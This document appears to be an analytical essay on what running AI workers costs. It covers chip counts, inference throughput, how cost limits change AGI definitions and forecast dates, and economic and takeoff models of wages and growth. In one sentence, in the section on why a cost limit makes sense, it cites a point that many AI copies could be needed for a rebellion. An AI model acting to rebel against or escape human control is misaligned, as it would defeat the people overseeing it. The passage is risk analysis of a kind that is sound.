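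Dean's hardware forecast has held up well so far. He expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch's later estimate was about 20 million sold and 16 million running. He is much less sure how a company would divide its chips, and calls that part a best guess.

His reason for the 6% still matters. AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think, so adding more researchers eventually just lengthens the wait for chips. In his forecast, the share of computing used for experiments rises from 14% to 35% during 2027, while the share used to run the researchers stays at 6%. METR's NanoGPT agents also spent most of their money on experiments.

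### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

The number of workers also depends on how fast each must work. Dean works through this tradeoff for 1,000 specialized inference chips, each with enough memory for one copy of a very large model and the working notes for 440 tasks.

| Setup | Copies working at once | Speed of each | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per chip, 440 tasks each | 440,000 | 45 tokens a second | 19.8 million tokens a second |
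| One model per ten chips, 10 tasks each | 1,000 | 1,350 tokens a second | 1.35 million tokens a second |

Making each copy 30 times faster cuts total output by 93%. The chips have to load the whole model from memory each time they add one token to each task, so each load produces few tokens when only a few tasks share it.

Epoch's calculation counts one model that thinks ten times as fast as a person as ten workers. This makes no difference for many separate tasks, such as customer queries. But on a proof or a long debugging job, where each step depends on the last, the fast model could finish in a day what would take ten people much longer, because they can't easily divide the work.

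### Long jobs need more memory

Agents' long histories also reduce the number of workers that today's chips can run. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculated how many tokens the world's 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model about as capable as GPT-5. The total depends heavily on how much text each request contains. The last column assumes 2.5 million output tokens per working day, near the middle of the range from METR's tasks.

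| Text read per 1,000 tokens written | Output per second, all chips | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 690 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 210 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 17 million |

Every row assumes the same chips. For each new token, a chip must reread its stored record of the earlier text, and a longer record leaves less room for serving other requests at the same time. Ordinary coding agents send about 25,000 tokens per request, but long sessions can reach several hundred thousand, so an AI worker that keeps a whole project in context falls near the bottom of the table or past its last row.

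The top row is far above the other worldwide estimates partly because Kimi K2.6 is probably much smaller than the leading closed models. These chips make up only about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so the rest could add more workers.

### Chips that are already busy

OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025 were already going to ChatGPT users and API customers. To run 7 million AI workers on the same chips, OpenAI would have had to turn those customers away.

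Spare capacity may be getting scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people use has been growing about tenfold a year. Some of that demand can move to smaller models that do the same work, but Anthropic has already cut its customers' quotas at peak hours. If AI workers mostly get their tasks during office hours, much of the night-time capacity goes unused. If all the work fell within the same eight hours, the chips could support only a third as many workers as Epoch's method implies.

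Heavy users also show that the amount of finished work per token varies. Nishball and colleagues report that SemiAnalysis uses nearly 5 billion tokens per employee per month. If a full-time AI analyst uses 7 to 30 million tokens per working day, that is equivalent to 8 to 34 AI analysts per employee. The firm is very happy with its agents but seems unlikely to get that much useful work from them. As at Swan AI, some of the tokens presumably go toward work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

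### When the best AI workers are expensive

These counts apply to tasks that AI can already do fairly cheaply. The first AI able to replace top experts might be much more expensive to run. Forecasters have often assumed that the computers used to train such a system could then run many millions of copies of it. Reasoning models make this less certain, because a developer that relied on longer thinking instead of more training might reach expert level sooner but be able to run far fewer copies.

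The cost ratio determines how many:

hours of expert work per hour = computing budget per hour / (cost ratio × expert's hourly price)

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or $5.7 million an hour. The table shows what that money would buy if OpenAI spent all of it on replacing experts who cost $300 an hour.

| Cost ratio | Hours of expert work per hour | Equivalent number of people on 40-hour weeks |
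|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 630,000 | 2.7 million |
| 1 | 19,000 | 80,000 |
| 10 | 1,900 | 8,000 |

At a cost ratio of 0.03, roughly what Woodruff found for successful software runs, OpenAI could run millions of AI workers. At a ratio of 10, the same budget would pay for only 8,000. A company in that position might run few of them, since it could get more done with a larger number of cheaper, less capable models and save the expensive one for the hardest problems.

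The shortage probably wouldn't last long. If AI prices kept falling at the recent rate, the expensive AI would cost the same as the expert within 12 to 17 months and reach a ratio of 0.03 in about two and a half to three and a half years. The price could fall faster if the AI helped make itself cheaper to run, or if the first version was as wasteful as o3-preview on the ARC puzzles. By then, though, the company would probably have a better AI that was also expensive and scarce.

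## Must AI be as cheap as a person to count as human-level?

If the first AI to match top experts costs more to run than the experts cost to hire, some definitions would not count it as human-level, because they require AI to be cheaper than people. Other definitions ignore cost. Most definitions of both kinds are of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do.

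### Definitions with a cost limit

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about human-level AI since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the late 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Under the survey's definition, "high-level machine intelligence" exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." A separate question about "full automation of labor" applies the same test to every occupation. For both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. An AI could therefore qualify without being used, but not if it cost more than a worker.

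*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) sets a looser limit, allowing AGI to cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. To qualify as AGI, a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The definition of a "superhuman coder" in *AI 2027* limits the share of a company's computing budget the AI can use, instead of comparing its cost with wages. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) requires that a company be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. Each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

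Suppose a company spends $50 billion a year on computing and has 1,000 research engineers, each working 2,000 hours. Its superhuman coders would have to do the work of 30 × 30 × 1,000, or 900,000, top engineers for $2.5 billion, which is about $1.40 per hour of an engineer's work. If the company doubled its computing budget, this limit would double too, even if the AI and wages stayed the same. Lifland and Jurkovic also describe the requirement more simply as being 30 times faster and 30 times cheaper than the best human researchers.

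The same group now mainly forecasts an "automated coder," which only has to match the output of the project's human coders, again using 5% of the project's computing (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). If all 1,000 engineers in the example were coders, the limit would be $1,250 per hour-equivalent. An automated coder could therefore meet the definition while costing far more than the people it replaces.

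### Definitions that leave cost out

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work." An AI that did this work better than people but cost ten times as much would seem to qualify. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but doesn't define AGI again. He treats much cheaper AI infrastructure as a separate goal, needed for widespread prosperity.

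Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, sort AI systems into levels by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues argue that a definition shouldn't require deployment, because laws or social concerns could keep a capable system out of use. That reason doesn't rule out a cost limit, because a high running cost is a property of the system, unlike laws or social concerns.

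*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ..." It tests ten abilities, such as reasoning and memory, each worth 10% of the total score, and gives GPT-5 57%. Speed is one of the ten, so a system loses points for being slow but not for being expensive. The paper uses a separate term, "Replacement AI," for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, "more effectively and affordably" than people.

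### One system, several arrival dates

Suppose a developer finishes an AI in January 2030 that meets every definition's standard of ability and speed, but costs $1,000 to do what a person does in an hour. The people it could replace cost $100 an hour. The table shows when the AI would come within each definition's cost limit.

| Definition | Cost limit | Date if cost falls tenfold a year | Date if cost falls fivefold a year |
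|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, Competent AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI | None | January 2030 | January 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | $500 | April 2030 | June 2030 |
| High-level machine intelligence | $100 | January 2031 | June 2031 |
| Superhuman coder, at 30 times cheaper | $3.33 | June 2032 | July 2033 |

Even if costs fell tenfold a year, the same AI would meet one definition up to two and a half years later than another. High-level machine intelligence could come later than the table shows, because the AI has to be cheaper than workers at every task and the survey doesn't specify whose wages to use. At the tenfold rate, the AI would take about 2.7 years to become cheaper than a worker who costs $2 an hour.

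Lifland and Jurkovic made a similar estimate for real systems. They started from AI that can do the relevant coding at human cost and speed, and asked how long it would take to become fast and cheap enough to be a superhuman coder. Their medians were 6.9 and 6 months at 2024's rate of progress, but their 80% intervals ran from one month to three or four years. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch gave a median of 13.5 months.

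### Transformative AI

Some forecasters avoid the question of human-level ability and instead ask when AI will have a very large effect. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report forecast "transformative AI," which the AI Futures Project describes as AI with at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Holden Karnofsky had earlier used the term in much the same sense.

This definition has no price limit, but cost affects how much work the AI can do and so how large its impact can be. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is roughly $50 billion. If AI labor cost $1,000 for the equivalent of one hour of human work, that budget would buy 50 million hours, or a year's work from about 25,000 full-time workers. That is far too few to transform the economy by doing ordinary jobs, but they could still have a large effect if they discovered how to make AI much cheaper. An AI that fell short of human ability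 in many areas could also be transformative if it were cheap and useful enough.

### Why a cost limit makes sense

A very expensive AI would change little at first. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord calls the cost of AI relative to human wages a key factor in how AI will affect society. If AI did human-level work for 10 cents an hour, companies would try to move all kinds of jobs to it, but at $10,000 an hour they might hardly use it. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* includes cost in its definition of AGI, which must "cost-effectively replace humans" at more than 95% of economic activity. It uses this definition because world-changing effects might begin at about that point.

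A cost limit also makes claims about ability more precise. Many AIs can do a hard task if somebody pays for enough attempts, so what an AI "can do" depends partly on the budget. When o3-preview got its best score on the ARC puzzles, it cost over 900 times as much as a person. That score would count in full under a definition without a cost limit.

Some dangers also depend on running many copies of an AI. Ord's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, points out that if superhuman AI were expensive enough, the world wouldn't have enough computing power to run the copies needed for a rebellion.

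### What a few expensive copies could do

An employer has little reason to pay ten times the human price for work that is only as good as a person's. But speed can justify the price when a job is hard to divide among several people. If the $1,000 AI worked 30 times as fast as an expert, it could do 10,000 hours of research in about two weeks of continuous running. The research would cost $10 million, compared with $1 million for a person, who would need five years. A government trying to find a weakness in an enemy's systems might pay the difference. Secrecy or a shortage of experts could also justify the price.

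Ord suggests that even $1 million an hour could be worth paying in some cases. His example is a six-hour demonstration of superhuman AI at the United Nations, which would let governments examine such a system before it became cheap enough for wide use. Researchers could also study its motives and behavior during that time.

He is more worried about private use. A company or its home country's government could spend heavily on running a model for its own purposes while the public had access only to weaker versions. Many current rules focus on models that companies release, so outsiders might not know what the internal system could do. A safety rule that applied only once AI was as cheap as people could miss this period.

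A cost limit also makes the definition depend on wages. If AI halved wages, its own cost would also have to halve before it counted as human-level, though that would add less than four months if the cost were falling tenfold a year. For most purposes, it seems better to forecast separately when AI will be able to do the work and when it will be able to do it at a stated price. Hendrycks and colleagues make roughly this distinction by using separate terms, AGI and Replacement AI.

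### How long the expensive period could last

If the first human-level AI needs to think for a very long time or make many attempts, it could cost more than people, but cheap versions might follow soon. In the interview, Wiblin calculates that if costs fell tenfold a year, an AI that costs $10,000 an hour today would cost $10 an hour in three years, though he suspects the real decline is slightly slower.

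Ord replies that the decline will stop somewhere and that nobody knows where. It could stop while AI is still too expensive for almost all tasks. If the $1,000 system never got cheaper than $200 per hour-equivalent, it would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's limit within months but would never count as high-level machine intelligence for work that people do for $100.

The delay could also grow with each advance. Suppose newly possible work costs r times the human price today, and that this starting ratio grows by a factor of g each year. Once AI can do a particular kind of work, its cost falls by a factor of f each year. For an ability that AI first reaches T years from now:

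delay = (log r + T × log g) / log f

If r and f are both 10 and the starting ratio doesn't grow, the delay is always one year. If the starting ratio doubles each year, the delay is one year for an ability first reached today and 2.5 years for one first reached five years from now. Affordable AI would then keep improving, but more slowly than the best AI.

Ord thinks hourly costs at the frontier may be rising in this way. In METR's data, however, the cost of successful runs near each model's time horizon has stayed at about 3% of the human price. If that continued until human-level AI, the first such system could already be cheaper than people, and requiring it to match human wages would add no delay. The data make a steadily growing delay look unlikely for software work, but they are weaker evidence about abilities that no model has yet.

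### How survey wording changes the dates

Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. Both definitions require AI to be cheaper than people, so the cost condition can't explain the 69-year gap. The gap is strange because jobs consist largely of tasks, and an AI that can do every task should be able to do nearly every job.

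Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. It may be the wording, since only the question about machine intelligence told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents also had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and name one likely to be among the last that AI could take over. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates.

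Some respondents may also have predicted when employers would adopt AI, despite the instructions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same mistake when it describes full automation as requiring "economic deployment." The gap also appeared in the first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), where respondents put full automation 122 years away and machine intelligence about 45 years away.

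The forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, half the respondents estimated the probability of high-level machine intelligence by set years, which implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The others estimated the year in which set probabilities would be reached, which implied a 50% chance within 17 years. The 2047 figure combines both groups.

A survey could measure the effect of the cost condition by randomly assigning respondents the same definition with or without it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) includes both kinds of definition, but they also differ in other ways. The one without a cost condition requires AI to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker, while the other covers every task.

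More recent forecasts also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of cost:

| Who made the forecast | What has to exist | Cost limit | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | Cheaper than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labor | Cheaper than people | 2116 |
| Participants in an AI Futures Project survey | AI better than people at every cognitive task | None | 2030 |
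| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AGI | Five times the human cost | 2050 |
| The Institute's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI | Five times the human cost | 2047 |

(The 2030 date comes from the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Superforecasters are people with very good records on earlier forecasting questions.)

The 20-year gap between the 2030 and 2050 forecasts is probably mostly due to who answered and what else the questions required. Even if the first AGI cost 100 times as much as people, a tenfold yearly drop in cost would bring it within the Institute's limit in about 16 months.

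The Institute's dates are panelists' estimates of when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it will. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the median without that assumption would fall between those years. Somewhat confusingly, a footnote defines AGI as AI that beats the best human performance on most non-physical work, and sets no cost limit.

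The panel's dates may be too late. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed in May.

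## What do economic and takeoff models do with the cost of AI labor?

Once AI can do a job as well as a person, the cost of running it limits what people in that job can earn. Economists use this limit to study wages and growth. An AI takeoff is a rapid rise from useful AI to AI that can do nearly all mental work. Takeoff forecasters use the running cost to estimate how many AIs a company could run as researchers.

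### The wage ceiling

Suppose an AI is a perfect substitute for a worker. It needs k chip-hours to do an hour's worth of the work, and a chip rents for r dollars an hour. An employer can buy an hour-equivalent for r × k, so the wage for that work can't stay higher:

wage ≤ r × k

If the AI needs half a chip-hour to do an hour of human work and chips rent for $2 an hour, the ceiling on wages for that work is $1 an hour. An employer who pays people $20 an hour would save $19 an hour by switching to AI. Employers would keep switching until workers accepted $1 an hour or moved to work that AI can't do.

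### Why the chip price isn't fixed

A chip that could do two hours of $20-an-hour work every hour wouldn't keep renting for $2 an hour. Employers would bid the rent up to as much as $40, and at that price the ceiling on human wages is $20 an hour, the same as the old wage. Wages fall only when there are enough chips to bring the rent down.

Suppose a billion people do eight hours of mental work a day at $20 an hour, and the wage halves whenever the total supply of that work doubles. Each chip runs around the clock and does 48 hours' worth of work a day.

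| Chips doing this work | AI's share of the work | Wage | Chip rental per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Almost 0% | $20.00 | $40.00 |
| 16 million | 9% | $18.25 | $36.50 |
| 160 million | 49% | $10.20 | $20.40 |
| 1.6 billion | 91% | $1.89 | $3.77 |
| 3.17 billion | 95% | $1.00 | $2.00 |

The world had about 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. In this example, using all of them would lower the wage by less than 10% but raise the rental price to about $36, so chip owners would get most of the gain. If the AI needed ten times as many chip-hours, the same chips would lower the wage by only 19 cents and rent for about $4. While chips are scarce, a higher running cost therefore mostly reduces the number of AI workers and the income of chip owners. The demand curve is invented, so the exact prices are only illustrative.

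High rental prices would also lead companies to make more chips. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth, uses a price of about $40,000 for an H100. At $36.50 an hour, renting out the chip would recover that price in 46 days. But a new chip factory takes roughly two years to start production, and rapid expansion is very expensive in *GATE*, so the shortage could last for years.

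### Wages that rise and then fall

In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson built a growth model around machine workers. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard equation for output:

output = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

A is the level of technology, L is labor (human plus machine workers), K is ordinary capital such as factories, and M is ordinary computers. The exponents set how much each input matters. Ordinary computers and machine workers get cheaper at the same rate.

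At first, machine workers cost more than people, so nobody builds any. Ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise. Once machine workers are cheap enough, investors build them until human pay equals the yearly cost of owning one:

wage = computer price × (interest rate + yearly rate of price decline)

The second term covers the owner's loss as the computer gets cheaper. With 5% interest and prices that halve every two years (a continuous decline of about 35% a year), a $40,000 chip has to earn about $15,900 a year, or $1.81 an hour. This is close to the $2 rental price above, though it leaves out electricity and buildings. From then on, wages fall as fast as computer prices.

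Growth speeds up because machine workers can multiply much faster than people. In Hanson's example, annual growth rises from 4.3% to 45%, and the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If jobs done only by humans account for 5% of output, the economy doubles every 27 months and wages rise along with it.

If prices halved every two years, a tenfold higher running cost would delay the switch to machine workers by 6.6 years. If they kept falling 5- to 10-fold a year, as AI prices have recently, the delay would be 12 to 17 months. The higher cost wouldn't change the later growth rate, which depends on how fast prices fall. Hanson also assumes that investors can produce machine workers instantly, so his model has no chip shortage like the one in the table.

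### Wages that stop growing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also ties wages to computing, but in his model they eventually level off:

wage = value of a unit of computing × computing needed to replace the worker

This is the highest wage a worker can earn in the long run. People whose work isn't worth automating earn less, because if they earned more, automating their work would be profitable.

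Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't. Energy production might be bottleneck work, and live entertainment might be supplementary. As computing grows without limit, AI takes on all the bottleneck work. Doubling computing then roughly doubles output, so an extra chip stays equally valuable however many chips there are. In Hanson's model, by contrast, extra inputs add less and less to output, and investors keep adding cheaper computers until wages fall too.

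Wages in Restrepo's model stay level while output keeps growing, so labor's share of income falls toward zero. The share can't exceed:

computing needed to replace all workers / (that amount + the world's actual computing)

Restrepo puts current world computing capacity at 10²¹ operations per second. If replacing each of 3.6 billion workers takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, the low end of his range, replacing all of them takes 3.6 × 10²⁴. World computing would have to grow 3,600-fold for this formula to cap labor's share at half, and 360,000-fold to cap it at 1%.

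The path to that point could be gradual or sudden. If chips are the main constraint, AI takes over tasks gradually as computing gets cheaper. If AI's abilities are the main constraint, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task that only people could do. In text labeling and much software work, AI cost far less than people as soon as it was good enough to do the work, which fits the sudden path better. But those comparisons used today's prices, and chips could become the main constraint if AI could do most jobs at once.

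*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which tasks differ in complexity and AI automates the simpler ones first. If there are always enough tasks too complex for AI, wages may rise forever. If human abilities have an upper limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse. They can fall even earlier if automation moves workers into the remaining tasks faster than the economy builds the capital that makes those tasks valuable. Predicting wages therefore requires knowing how much work AI still can't do, not just that its price is falling.

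### Savings on individual tasks

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses the cost of AI more directly. His main formula, as *Contra Acemoglu on AI* summarizes it, is:

productivity gain = share of GDP from tasks affected by AI × average cost saving

In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. A 13% cost saving on tasks worth 5% of GDP would give about that much.

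The next table keeps the 5% share and changes the cost ratio. It treats the human cost as the whole cost of each task.

| AI cost as a share of human cost | Saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (GPT-5 on GDPval, with review and redos) | 15% | 0.75% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 3.5% |
| 0.03 (successful software runs) | 97% | 4.85% |
| 0.003 | 99.7% | 4.99% |

Cutting AI's cost tenfold adds 1.35 percentage points when the ratio starts at 0.3, but only 0.14 points when it starts at 0.03. Once AI is cheap, increasing the number of tasks it can do matters much more than cutting its cost further.

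The formula measures savings on existing work, so it misses anything people do only because AI makes it affordable. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu also dismisses AI's effect on research in a single sentence, and says that greater use of computing in research could double productivity growth. This omission is serious in a forecast of AI's total effect, but the formula is still a reasonable way to estimate the direct savings from tasks that AI takes over.

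### Running costs that vary by task

*GATE* gives each task its own running cost:

AI workers on a task = computing assigned to it / computing needed per worker

The easiest tasks need 10¹⁵ operations per worker per year, a figure based on early software that read printed characters. The hardest need 10²⁴, somewhat more than estimates for a human brain. *GATE* starts in 2025 with 10²⁸ operations a year available to run AI. The table shows how many workers this could supply if all of it went to one kind of task.

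| Task | Operations per worker per year | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 10¹⁵ | 10 trillion |
| Middle of the ranking | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 300 million |
| Hardest | 10²⁴ | 10,000 |

These are minimum costs for a model with enough training. A model with a tenth of the training that a task requires can still do it by thinking longer, at about 100 times the minimum cost. Extra thinking can multiply the cost by at most 100,000, and the model can't do tasks that would need more than that.

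Running costs rise by nine orders of magnitude from the easiest task to the hardest. Making every task ten times as expensive therefore has the same effect on the number of workers as moving about 11% of the way up the difficulty ranking. A single worker count for the whole economy does not show most of this variation.

### How many copies can run when training ends?

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of mental tasks to 100%. A task counts as automatable only if automating it would be profitable, firms could make the necessary changes within a year, and there are enough chips to replace everyone doing it.

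His best guess is that, with 2020's methods, training AI to do every mental task would take 10³⁶ operations, and training AI to do 20% of them would take 10³². Better algorithms, better chips and more spending all help close this 10,000-fold gap. Without help from AI, closing it would take about eight years in a simple version of the calculation. In the full model, AI speeds up its own development, and the median estimate across 10,000 simulations is about three years.

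The computers that trained an AI can then run copies of it:

copies = training operations / (training time in seconds × operations per second to run one copy)

Davidson assumes that running a copy takes 10¹⁶ operations per second. If training takes 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months, the formula gives 10 trillion copies, which matches his estimate. Only tens of thousands of people work on software for leading AI systems, so even a small fraction of the copies would vastly outnumber them.

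A tenfold higher running cost matters much more if training turns out to be cheap:

| Operations needed for training | Copies at 10¹⁶ operations per second | Copies at ten times the running cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ (Davidson's best guess) | 10 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 10³¹ (his more aggressive median) | 100 million | 10 million |
| 10²⁸ | 100,000 | 10,000 |

In the top row, a company has far more AI researchers than it could use, whichever cost applies. In the bottom row, at the higher cost, it has about as many AI researchers as there are people already working at the leading AI companies. Davidson warns that below 10²⁸ there may not be enough copies to speed up research much.

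Running costs can also affect when full automation arrives. Davidson suggests that a hundredfold increase in thinking time might make up for a tenfold smaller training run. At that rate, an AI that is ten times as expensive to run needs about three times as much training to do the same work within the same computing budget. At the pace in his simple calculation, the extra training would delay full automation by about a year, or less if AI were already speeding up research.

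*GATE*, published two years later, barely changes the training requirement, which it puts at 10³⁶·⁵. It mainly revises the cost of AI labor by giving each task its own running cost and including the expense of expanding chip production quickly.

### Tasks that AI can't do

Even an unlimited number of AI workers would increase output only so much if people still had to do some essential tasks. Davidson and *GATE* both use an equation in which tasks depend on one another, so a shortage in one limits the value of the rest. With x as the share of tasks AI can do and N as the size of the AI workforce relative to the human one:

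output multiplier = [x × (N / x)^ρ + (1 − x) × (1 / (1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The more negative ρ is, the harder it is for extra work on one task to make up for a shortage in another. Davidson's best guess is −0.5. The table assumes that AI can do half the tasks, people move freely to the rest, and other inputs don't limit output.

| AI workforce relative to human workforce | Output compared with no AI |
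|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 2 times |
| 10 | 4.6 times |
| 100 | 6.6 times |
| Unlimited | 8 times |

(In the first row, people still do some of the tasks that AI can do, so total labor simply rises by 10%.)

A tenfold fall in running costs raises output by 82% between the first and second rows, but by only 43% when the number of AI workers per person goes from 10 to 100. Today there are fewer AI workers per person than in the first row. The 7 million AI workers that Epoch AI estimates could run on OpenAI's chips would add 0.2% to a workforce of 3.6 billion. Epoch AI concludes that this would be too few for explosive growth even if AI could do every job.

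Machines and buildings can also limit output. Davidson's rough guess is that without more physical capital, unlimited AI able to do all mental work would raise GDP only about sixfold. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* estimates that such bottlenecks will limit AI's boost to growth to between 3% and 9% a year in the near future, probably toward the lower end. That would still be very fast by historical standards.

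Restrepo replies that bottlenecks are temporary, since AI will eventually do all the work that growth depends on. This follows from his assumption that some finite amount of computing can replace any worker. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that computing could replace athletes, because people watch sports partly for the human struggle. They add that this may not matter, since growth can continue without more athletes. Rare minerals are a more serious problem, since growth may require more of them and AI workers alone can't supply them.

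### Comparative advantage

Another argument is that people will keep their jobs even if AI is better at everything, because companies will use scarce chips where AI's advantage is greatest. Suppose an hour of chip time is worth $100 in drug research, and AI needs half an hour of chip time to do what a bookkeeper does in an hour. Using AI instead of the bookkeeper then means giving up $50 of research for each hour of the bookkeeper's work, so a bookkeeper who charges $30 an hour keeps the job.

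The argument is sound, but it doesn't guarantee a good wage. If chips become so plentiful that another chip-hour adds only $2 of research, the bookkeeper can't charge more than $1. Restrepo also argues that complete specialization wouldn't last. If AI did some essential tasks and people did the others, the AI tasks would expand while the human tasks stayed nearly fixed, so companies would eventually use chips for the human tasks too. Hanson notes that wages could even fall below what people need to survive.

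A low dollar wage may not make workers poorer, though, because AI would also make many goods cheaper. Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much in real terms as they would without AI, if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If wages fell below that level, some workers could set up an AI-free zone and produce for one another as before.

Restrepo acknowledges that the proof is less reassuring once land, energy and minerals are scarce. Workers in the zone would have to compete for them with AI companies that could pay far more. Thompson and colleagues point out that the proof compares a fully automated economy with one that has no automation, while today's workers already benefit from some. The proof also covers total wages, so particular workers could still lose badly.

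### Research needs experiments too

Adding AI researchers might not speed up AI development much if laboratories don't have enough computing power for experiments. In METR's NanoGPT contest, experiments already made up most of the cost of a typical agent's run. Inference Magazine argues that running AI researchers takes chips away from experiments, so a company should run them only if their ideas are better than those of its best people.

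That conclusion is too strong if the AI researchers take little computing to run. The article quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that ten times as much computing would make work on the Gemini models about five times faster, which implies that speed rises with computing to the power of 0.7. Moving 1% of experimental computing to AI researchers would then slow progress by 0.7%, and moving 10% would slow it by 7%. If the same group of AI researchers took ten times as much computing to run, they would therefore have to make up for a slowdown about ten times as large.

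The benefit could still be larger. If speed also rises with research labor to the power of 0.3, doubling that labor makes progress 23% faster. If doubling it with AI researchers used 10% of the computing, the net gain would be about 14%, even if they were no better than the human ones. These figures are only illustrative, because there is so little evidence for the exponents. If researchers are already waiting for chips, extra researchers might add almost nothing.

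Davidson's model includes this limit by treating the computing power used for experiments as a separate input to software research. He still expects less than a year between AI that can do all mental work and AI far beyond human ability. He thinks the first doubling of software efficiency in that period would probably take a month or less, but acknowledges that experiments or long training runs could slow it down.

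### Assumed costs and measured costs

Epoch AI estimates that 10²⁵ operations a day is equivalent to 7 million workers, or about 5 × 10¹³ operations per second for each worker over an eight-hour day. The table compares this figure with those in the models. The last column assumes that an H100 does 10¹⁵ operations per second and rents for $2 an hour.

| Source | Operations per second while working | Chip cost per hour-equivalent |
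|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from actual token use | 5 × 10¹³ | $0.10 |
| *GATE*, easiest tasks | 1.4 × 10⁸ | Almost nothing |
| *GATE*, hardest tasks | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | $278 |
| Davidson, all mental tasks | 10¹⁶ | $20 |
| Restrepo, human brain | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | $20 to $2,000 |

(The *GATE* rows spread a worker's yearly computing over 2,000 hours. Real chips reach only 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed, so actual costs would be several times higher in every row.)

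The measured computing power per worker is about 200 times lower than Davidson assumed. Part of the gap comes from better algorithms, since his figure is for 2020 methods. The rest may come from the tasks, because Epoch AI measured only work that AI can already do. Even at the unfavorable end of Epoch AI's range, 400,000 workers, each worker would need about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is less than a tenth of Davidson's figure. If harder work needs similarly little computing power, far more copies could run than his formula gives for the same amount of training.

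Thompson and colleagues are less optimistic about harder work. They say AI would cost orders of magnitude more than people on many tasks today, and that progress in chips has slowed. Annual improvement in microprocessors' performance per dollar fell from 48% around 2000 to 8% by 2013. They cite the MIT study of vision systems, in which people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades even if automation costs halved every year. But better algorithms can reduce k even when r stops falling, and the vision estimates assume that each firm builds its own system.

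One of their examples is out of date. In October 2025, they noted that the best AI scored only 16% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 62% for the average person, even though the cost per puzzle had risen more than a thousandfold. By July 2026, DeepSeek's model had nearly matched that average for a few cents per puzzle. The model may have been trained on such puzzles, so this is only modest evidence that other difficult tasks will become cheap as quickly.
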